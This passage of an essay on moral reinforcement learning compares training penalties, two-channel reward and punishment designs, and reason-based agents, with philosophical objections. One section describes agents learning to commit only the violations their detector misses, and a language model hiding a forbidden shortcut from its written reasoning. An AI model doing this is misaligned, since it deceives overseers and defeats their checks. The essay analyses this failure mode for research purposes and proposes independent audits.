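Mujtaba and colleagues' correction led to slightly fewer violations in total than the training penalty, and they conclude that it produces more ethical behaviour. But the penalty removed most of the excess violations and lowered the agent's score by only 2 percentage points, compared with 14 for the correction at α = 0.5. At α = 1, the corrected agent scored no higher than a random player.

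The correction works better for preventing one kind of violation. Each corrected agent targeted a single kind, and the totals in the table average over these agents. The agents corrected to avoid killing had a killing score of 50, compared with 102 for the agent with the training penalty. An operator can also change the target without retraining the agent. But Mujtaba and colleagues showed that the same method can reverse earlier moral training. For killing and deception, it brought violations close to the level of the agent trained only for points.

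Later work reports a better balance between reward and violations in at least one game. In *Pendragon Rising*, a method from *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) reduced violations from 30.0 to 8.2 per cent and kept 76 per cent of the reward, although it used the game's own annotations to identify a safe fallback action.

### Wrongs that escape the penalty

The classifiers in Mujtaba and colleagues' study caught 89.6 per cent of violations on average. An agent penalised by such a classifier can learn to choose the violations that the classifier misses. Suppose a game offers 100 violations that earn reward and the classifier misses 10. A successful learner gives up the 90 that are punished and keeps committing the other 10. The classifier then detects no violations, although the agent still commits them.

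False alarms are also a problem. Killing is rare in these games, with nearly 100 examples in the data against almost 20,000 choices that involve no killing. A classifier that was wrong 10 per cent of the time in both directions would catch about 90 killings and flag about 2,000 harmless choices. An agent that avoided everything flagged would give up many innocent ways of earning points, which may help explain why the strongest correction lowered scores so much.

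Punishing one wrong can also push an agent towards another. Mujtaba and colleagues found that when killing and physical harm fell, deception and spying tended to rise, and vice versa. They suggest that the games often offer a milder wrong as the alternative, such as lying to a guard instead of killing him. Lying is better if the agent must do one or the other, but a designer who counts only killings would miss the increase in deception.

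Even a detector written into the game can undercount violations. The Craftax agents lost 10 points for any step that contained a violation, so killing two animals in one step brought the same penalty as killing one. Singh and colleagues counted every death when they evaluated the agents, so their results avoid this undercount.

A penalty could also teach an agent to hide its wrongdoing. If a designer penalises a language model for mentioning a forbidden shortcut in its written reasoning, the model can avoid the penalty by taking the shortcut without mentioning it.

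A separate punishment channel would not solve this problem, since it would record a zero for every wrong the detector missed. Researchers need a second way of finding wrongs that is not used in training. The annotations serve this purpose in the text games. Outside a game, people would probably have to check a sample of the agent's conduct.

### The missing comparison

None of these studies compares an agent that has separate channels for moral punishment and moral reward with an otherwise identical agent that learns from their sum. Singh and colleagues come closest. They carefully compare rules for combining two scores, but the scores are game points and an ethical penalty. Wu and Lin used both punishments and rewards but added them to the task reward. The public civility game tested the effect of removing signals rather than separating them. The robot maze experiments tested separate channels,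 but on collisions rather than moral choices.

A suitable experiment could start with Wu and Lin's room of babies. One agent would learn from a single number, such as +1 for comforting a baby and −3 for hurting one. A second would receive the same signals in two channels, update both using the same next action, and add their values. In theory the two agents should behave alike, so any difference would indicate a fault in the set-up. The researchers could then change one feature at a time, first letting each channel update using its own best next action and then replacing addition with another rule. Every agent would need the same discount factor, amount of training and tuning effort, because differences in such settings made the robot results hard to interpret.

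The room would also need cases in which the agent can do good only by causing harm. Suppose two crying babies are behind a quiet one, and the agent can reach them only by hurting the quiet one. An agent that adds the scores would refuse, since 2 − 3 = −1, and so would an agent with a lexicographic rule that puts avoiding harm first. With four crying babies, the first agent would go ahead, since 4 − 3 = 1, and the second would still refuse. Training on rooms with two crying babies and testing on rooms with four would show whether the rule makes a difference in situations the designer did not plan for.

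The researchers should count the babies hurt during training as well as afterwards, because the main claim for worst-case learning is that it makes early behaviour safer. They would also have to decide in advance whether hurting one baby to comfort four is wrong, because otherwise they could call either result a success.

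## Which moral judgements two scores capture and which they leave out

If one act brings a benefit of 8 and a harm of 8, and another brings neither, both sum to 0, so a scalar reward gives them the same score. Separate scores preserve the difference, as (8, −8) and (0, 0). Choosing which of two identical cups to hand a guest is a (0, 0) decision that a coin toss could settle. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Dilemmas* describes a choice, taken from Jean-Paul Sartre, in which either option does great good and great harm. A student wants to join the fight against the Germans, who killed his brother in 1940, but he is his mother's one consolation in life.

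An agent with two scores can tell these cases apart. Its designer could, for example, have it ask a person for help whenever its best option scores above 5 for benefit and below −5 for harm.

### What a justified wrong leaves behind

Breaking a dinner promise to save a drowning child is an easier choice, but a sum also hides the broken promise. If the rescue counts for 100 and the broken promise for −2, the sum is 98, the same as for a rescue worth 98 that broke no promise. Only the pair (100, −2) shows that the rescuer may have something to apologise for.

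Bernard Williams and Ruth Marcus argued that moral residue, such as guilt that remains after a choice, shows that some conflicts have no right answer. Sartre's student would appropriately feel guilty whichever option he chose, and since guilt is appropriate only if a person has done wrong, he does wrong either way.

Opponents attack both premises. An army medic who has to amputate a soldier's leg without enough anaesthetic will regret the pain, but she has done nothing wrong. Insisting that the student should feel guilt, not just regret, assumes what the argument is meant to prove. People can also owe something without having done wrong. W. D. Ross held that someone who breaks a trivial promise to a friend in order to help a person in need should make it up to the friend. Fives (2024) objects that Williams needs a further step to explain why anyone should regret not acting on a defeated reason.

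A score of −2 does not settle this dispute, because it could stand for a wrong, a regrettable loss or a debt to a friend, and it doesn't identify the friend. The score also drops out of the agent's calculations once the agent breaks the promise, because action values cover only the future. The agent will apologise only if the designer adds "owes an apology" to the state and rewards or punishes what the agent does next. A scalar learner could learn to apologise in the same way, so the second score adds only a record that an engineer can read.

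The norms-and-praise formalism cannot easily record even that the agent broke a promise to save a child. It doesn't allow norms to conflict, so it cannot have one norm that requires the agent to keep the promise and another that requires it to save the child. The designer can add an exception for emergencies to the first norm, but then the rescue brings no punishment and the broken promise goes unrecorded. Combining harm and benefit into one total and then splitting it by sign also loses the record. The record survives only if the harm and benefit scores come from separate sources.

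### Whether a score can express right and wrong

Knoks and Slavkovik conclude that a signal can measure how good an act is, or how strong a reason is, but not whether the act is right, because signals come in degrees while right and wrong do not.

In *The Deontic, the Evaluative, and the Fitting*, Berker (2022) defends the premise about right and wrong. He argues that no act is "more required" than another or "somewhat forbidden", and that mere permissibility is not a midpoint between required and forbidden. If either of two antidotes would save a patient, giving the first is neither required nor forbidden, but nobody would describe it as in between. Berker criticises a well-known psychology study that had people rate acts from 1 (forbidden) through 4 (permissible) to 7 (obligatory), because it is hard to say what a 3 would mean.

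Some philosophers think acts can be right or wrong by degrees. Peterson, in *Ethics in the Gray Area*, points to discussions of degrees of wrongness in utilitarianism. One argument from ordinary language is that if most competent speakers often call acts a bit right and a bit wrong, then the concepts of right and wrong allow for degrees.

A designer's best reply accepts both premises and says that rightness can belong to the policy instead of the signal. In the norms-and-praise formalism, a policy that accumulates any punishment is not ethical, which is a yes-or-no test. Knoks and Slavkovik allow this, since they apply "right" and "wrong" to policies as well as to actions in a state. The design also fits Berker's distinction between the forbidden, which just lacks permission, and the bad, which is the opposite of good and doesn't merely lack goodness. Checking whether the punishment is zero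 is enough to detect a forbidden act, while praise needs a scale.

The test works only if some policy can pass it. In William Styron's novel *Sophie's Choice*, a concentration camp guard makes a mother choose which of her two children will die, and says he will kill both if she refuses. Every option violates a norm that requires her to save each child. Philosophers who deny that real dilemmas exist reply that she is required only to save one or the other. If the designer writes the norm that way, the mother can pass the test, but the designer has then resolved the conflict before the agent starts learning.

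### One kind of good and one kind of bad

Knoks and Slavkovik also object that moral considerations differ in kind. A channel loses this difference because it turns them all into amounts of the same thing. Suppose a care robot could get a patient help sooner by revealing her secret or by gripping her arm hard enough to bruise it, and the designer scores either act at −4. The score doesn't record that the betrayal calls for an apology and an explanation, while the bruise calls for an ice pack. Knoks and Slavkovik add that reasons should be more than numbers that can always be summed.

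Adding a separate reward function for each moral value, with one channel for betrayal, another for injury and so on, may capture some of what two scores leave out. But it abandons the two-channel idea. The result is ordinary multi-objective learning, in which the split between good and bad has no special role.

A designer could compromise by keeping two channels and labelling each entry, for example "betrayal, −4". The agent could then explain its choice, but it would still treat a betrayal and a bruise as interchangeable if their scores were equal.

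Whether this matters depends on whether there are wrongs that no benefit can make up for. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Lisa Tessman distinguishes negotiable moral requirements, where some other good can make up for a breach, from non-negotiable ones, where nothing can. A single punishment channel can distinguish them only by the size of the punishment. The designer could assign large punishments to non-negotiable wrongs and use a curve that caps how much punishment rewards can offset. But then enough broken dinner promises would add up to a punishment that no benefit could outweigh.

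### Considerations that change in importance

In Plato's *Republic*, Socrates argues that someone who has borrowed a weapon should not return it if its owner has since gone mad. In this case, preventing harm matters more than repaying a debt. As Ross pointed out in 1930, keeping a promise can matter more when the harm is mild and the promise is important. Knoks and Slavkovik raise this point as an objection to agents that rank moral values in a fixed order.

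A fixed weight works better than a fixed ranking because the scores themselves vary. If returning the weapon scores −50 for the harm it causes, and keeping the weapon scores −1 for the broken promise, then keeping it has the higher sum. If breaking a promise to drive someone to an operation scores −10, and keeping that promise scores −1 because a neighbour's laundry is left out in the rain, then keeping the promise has the higher sum.

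Cases are harder when a consideration matters more in one setting than in another. The same false statement is serious in court but part of the game in poker. A reward can depend on the state, so the designer could score the statement at −10 in court and 0 in poker, but the designer has to foresee the settings.

Rosen, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *MoralityGym*, illustrate how much depends on the ranking. They built 98 small environments based on the trolley problem. In one, a robot can do nothing, in which case five people die, flip a switch, in which case three die, or push a bystander onto the track, in which case only the bystander dies. One norm prohibits causing harm by a personal act such as a push, and the other says to minimise deaths. Each norm yields a score from 0 to 1, and the higher-ranked norm gets 200 times the weight of the other. Their formula gives these overall scores:

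| Action | If avoiding personal harm ranks first | If minimising deaths ranks first |
|---|---|---|
| Do nothing (five die) | 0.995 | 0.005 |
| Flip the switch (three die) | 0.997 | 0.403 |
| Push the bystander (one dies) | 0.004 | 0.796 |

Under the first ranking, the robot is penalised 0.002 more for letting five people die than for letting three die. The norm against personal harm measures only the probability that a push causes harm, so a push that broke the bystander's arm would count as much as one that killed him. Rosen and colleagues describe human norms as dependent on context. A designer can write a different ranking for each scenario, but the agent doesn't work out when the ranking should change.

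### Accidents, failed attempts and promises

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a careful driver, Bill, who has the right of way when a seven-year-old on a sled skids under his car and dies. Bill could not have seen the boy and is not at fault, though he feels something like guilt. A hypothetical nurse stirs what she thinks is poison into a patient's tea, but the jar contained sugar and the patient is fine. A punishment signal that responds to harm gives Bill −1 and the nurse 0, even though the nurse deserves punishment and Bill does not.

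Action values do better than individual signals here because they average over chance. If one careful drive in ten million kills someone, driving has a punishment value of −0.0000001. If poisoning works nine times out of ten, its value is −0.9. An agent with these values would drive but not poison anyone, so signals based on outcomes can teach sensible choices without measuring blame. But a reliable average requires many experiences. With a learning rate of 0.5, a single accident like Bill's would lower the value of driving from 0 to −0.5.

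To judge the particular act, the scoring program needs information about what the agent knew. If the state includes the label on the jar and the view from the driver's seat, the program can score each act by the harm that this evidence made likely. It then gives the nurse a heavy punishment and Bill almost none.

Intention is harder to record. Diverting a trolley to save five people and pushing a man in front of it both score (5, −1) if each life counts as 1. The scores show that the agent expected a death, but not whether the death was the means of saving the five. Rosen and colleagues handle this case by adding a norm about personal harm. But two nurses might give the same dose of morphine with the same knowledge of the risk, one to relieve pain and the other to kill. No fact about the patient or the drug distinguishes the two acts. A designer could test a machine's intention by checking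 whether it would still give the dose if the dose relieved no pain, or if it carried no risk of death.

Promises are easier to handle because someone can record them. If an agent promises on Monday to come to dinner on Friday, Friday's surroundings may show no sign of the promise. A reward based only on those surroundings would then score skipping dinner the same whether or not the agent had promised to come. If the state also records the promise, a single reward is enough.

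Each promise the agent might have made doubles the number of states, so ten promises multiply it by 1,024. Methods that have to examine every state soon become impractical. In her 2025 master's thesis, *Integrating Reason-Based Moral Decision-Making in the Reinforcement Learning Architecture*, Lisa Dargasz applied Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues' method for finding the ethical weight to a simulated river crossing. When she enlarged the grid from 7 × 7 to 9 × 9 and added people and bridges, the calculation exceeded her two-hour limit.

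The scores also affect an agent's willingness to make promises. An agent that loses points for breaking promises and gains nothing for keeping them scores best by never promising anything. If it gains points for keeping them, it can collect unlimited points by making and keeping trivial promises.

Commitments can change behaviour even among agents with the same moral theories. *Moral Rebel Agents* (Muñoz-Avila and Aha, 2026) compares agents that may depart from a user's task when a moral obligation arises. Two of them combined utilitarian reasoning with moral rules, but only one also tried to preserve its commitment to the task, and the two behaved substantially differently.

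### Doing right for the wrong reason

According to Knoks and Slavkovik, a person who donates to Doctors Without Borders because people are dying responds well to the situation, but someone who makes the same donation to look good, or because most doctors have brown eyes, does not. They would call only the first response "fitting". This suggests an objection to learning ethics from rewards. An agent trained with punishments avoids lying because it would lose points, which is not what makes lying wrong. Adding a reward signal only gives it another reason of this kind, that honesty gains points.

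One reply is that the objection rests on confusing how an agent learned with what it responds to. Once training is over, an agent can act without receiving any points. Its policy may respond to something that matters morally, such as a person in the road, and engineers can test whether it does. For example, a robot that stops for people in yellow vests but not for people in dark coats has learned to respond to vests rather than people. Dargasz accepts that artificial agents lack genuine motives in the human sense. If so, no machine could meet the objection's standard, however it learned.

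An agent trained on punishments can learn to commit the wrongs that its detector misses, but an agent that responded to the wrong itself would not. This difference matters in practice, even to someone who doubts that machines have motives. Another reply, that only conduct matters because a pedestrian is just as safe whatever the robot's reasons, holds only while the robot is punished for exactly the acts that are wrong.

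### An agent that learns reasons

Dargasz's alternative is a *reason-based artificial moral agent*, or RBAMA. It has to deliver a package across a narrow bridge over dangerous water. People also cross the bridge. The agent may push them off by colliding with them, and sometimes they fall in by themselves.

The agent stores its moral knowledge as rules that link a fact to a duty. For example, if someone is in the water, the agent should rescue them, and if someone is on the bridge, it should not push them off. At each step, the agent checks which facts hold, works out whether it can fulfil all the resulting duties, and follows the higher-ranked rule if it can't. When the only binding duty is to avoid something, a filter blocks the risky actions and the agent carries on with its delivery. When the duty is a task, such as a rescue, a separately trained neural network takes over.

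The agent starts with no rules and learns them from a *moral judge*. *Acting for the Right Reasons* (2024), an earlier paper on the same design, gives an example where the agent has learned a duty to rescue people from drowning and a duty to wait while a bridge is occupied, but has not ranked them. When it must step onto an occupied bridge to reach a drowning person, it picks a duty at random and waits. A judge who puts rescue first then tells it which duty it should have followed and which fact gave rise to that duty. From then on, the agent ranks rescue above waiting. With a punishment of −1 instead, it would have learned only that waiting was bad.

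Dargasz compared her agent with one trained by the norms-and-praise method, which punished it for pushing people and rewarded it for rescuing them. She tested each agent in 1,000 episodes.

| | Reason-based agent | Norms-and-praise agent |
|---|---|---|
| Deliveries | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Episodes with someone in the water | 631 | 874 |
| Rescues | 631 | 874 |
| People pushed off the bridge | 44 | 0 |

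The reason-based agent pushed someone only when its two duties conflicted, as its judge had taught it to. The other agent waited one step for the bridge to clear, since the drowning person could last that long. It also waited at the spot where people fell in. The reason-based agent often finished its delivery before anyone fell, which is why the number of rescues differed.

On these results, the agent with two moral signals did better. Dargasz argues that it had learned details of the simulation that a real robot would not have, such as how long a person takes to drown. When she moved the spot where people fell in, the two-signal agent made 61 rescues in 791 episodes with someone in the water. But her agent made only 99 in 396, because its rescue network had also learned the old spot. To fix this, she had to retrain only that network, whereas the other agent needed a new ethical weight and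 complete retraining. The test shows that her agent is easier to repair, but not that it handles change better.

Her agent also ignores probabilities. In a further test, Dargasz placed it in the bridge dilemma 1,000 times and gave each collision an even chance of pushing the person off. When the drowning person had a 10 per cent chance of dying at each step, the agent arrived in time in 761 runs and pushed someone 456 times. When that chance was 30 per cent, it arrived in time in only 413 runs and pushed someone 450 times, yet it still put rescue first. Knoks and Slavkovik's complaint about fixed rankings applies here too, because learning a ranking from a judge doesn't make the ranking sensitive to context. A judge could teach more specific rules, but Dargasz acknowledges that the current design has no straightforward way to account for probabilities.

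The agent still uses reward, since its networks learn to carry out each duty from scores that Dargasz wrote by hand. To protect people on the bridge, she trained a network to find the action most likely to push someone off, and then blocked that action. That network resembles the punishment channel in Wang and Uchibe's robots, which also learns how to bring about the worst result.

The hand-written scores did not always match what the judge wanted. The bridge network was penalised only for pushes, so the agent learned to step onto an occupied bridge, which the judge considered a violation. The rescue network was rewarded only when nobody was left in the water, so it saved the nearest person first, while the judge wanted it to start with whoever had fallen in first. In both cases, the judge's feedback addressed the agent's reasons, which were already right, so its behaviour did not change.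 The design no longer uses numbers to decide which duty comes first, but it still uses them to define what counts as fulfilling a duty.

### Whose judgements fill the channels

An agent that learns from moral scores treats whatever scores highest as right. Knoks and Slavkovik discuss an early paper by David Abel and colleagues in which an agent doesn't know whether it should bake a cake for three people or kill them. It can ask a companion first, and if the answer is "kill", killing earns a reward of 3. By the system's built-in standard, killing is then right, and splitting the reward into two channels would not change that.

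In Dargasz's tests, the judge was a program that followed her own rules. She wants people to take over the role, but she warns that relying on public opinion could commit the designer, perhaps unknowingly, to the view that morality is whatever most people approve of. She suggests involving ethicists and starting the agent off with reasons that many moral theories support.

Even careful judges disagree. The raters in Dai and colleagues' study of language models agreed on which answer was safer only about two thirds of the time. If two judges score an act for benefit and harm, the designer might average their scores.

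| | First judge | Second judge | Average pair | Sum of the average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both find the act neutral | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | 0 |
| Both find it mixed | (4, −4) | (4, −4) | (4, −4) | 0 |
| They disagree | (8, 0) | (0, −8) | (4, −4) | 0 |

The pair of average scores distinguishes a neutral act from one that is mixed or disputed, which their sum cannot do. But the pair does not show whether the judges agree that an act is mixed or disagree about whether it is good or bad. An agent might reasonably weigh benefit against harm in a mixed case, whereas a disagreement raises the question of who should decide. The designer has to keep each judge's scores to tell the two cases apart.

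Averaging causes a different problem for norms. Suppose one judge in ten thinks serving meat is forbidden and the other nine think it is permitted. The average punishment is −0.1. If an ethical policy must incur no punishment, the one judge has a veto. If the agent instead adds its punishment and reward scores, a guest's enjoyment worth 0.2 outweighs the punishment, even though this judge considers the act strictly forbidden. A majority vote would set the punishment to 0. A punishment of −0.1 could also mean a one-in-ten chance of breaking a norm that everyone accepts, and the score alone would not distinguish the two cases.

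The order of calculation also matters for praise, because the norms-and-praise formalism turns negative evaluations into 0. If one judge rates an act at 1 and another at −1, averaging the ratings first gives a reward of 0, while turning the −1 into 0 before averaging gives 0.5.

Learning from reasons does not avoid the problem. The algorithm in Dargasz's thesis adds each new ranking to the old ones and never removes any. If one judge ranks the duty to rescue above the duty not to push, and another later ranks them the other way round, the agent ends up with each duty ranked above the other.
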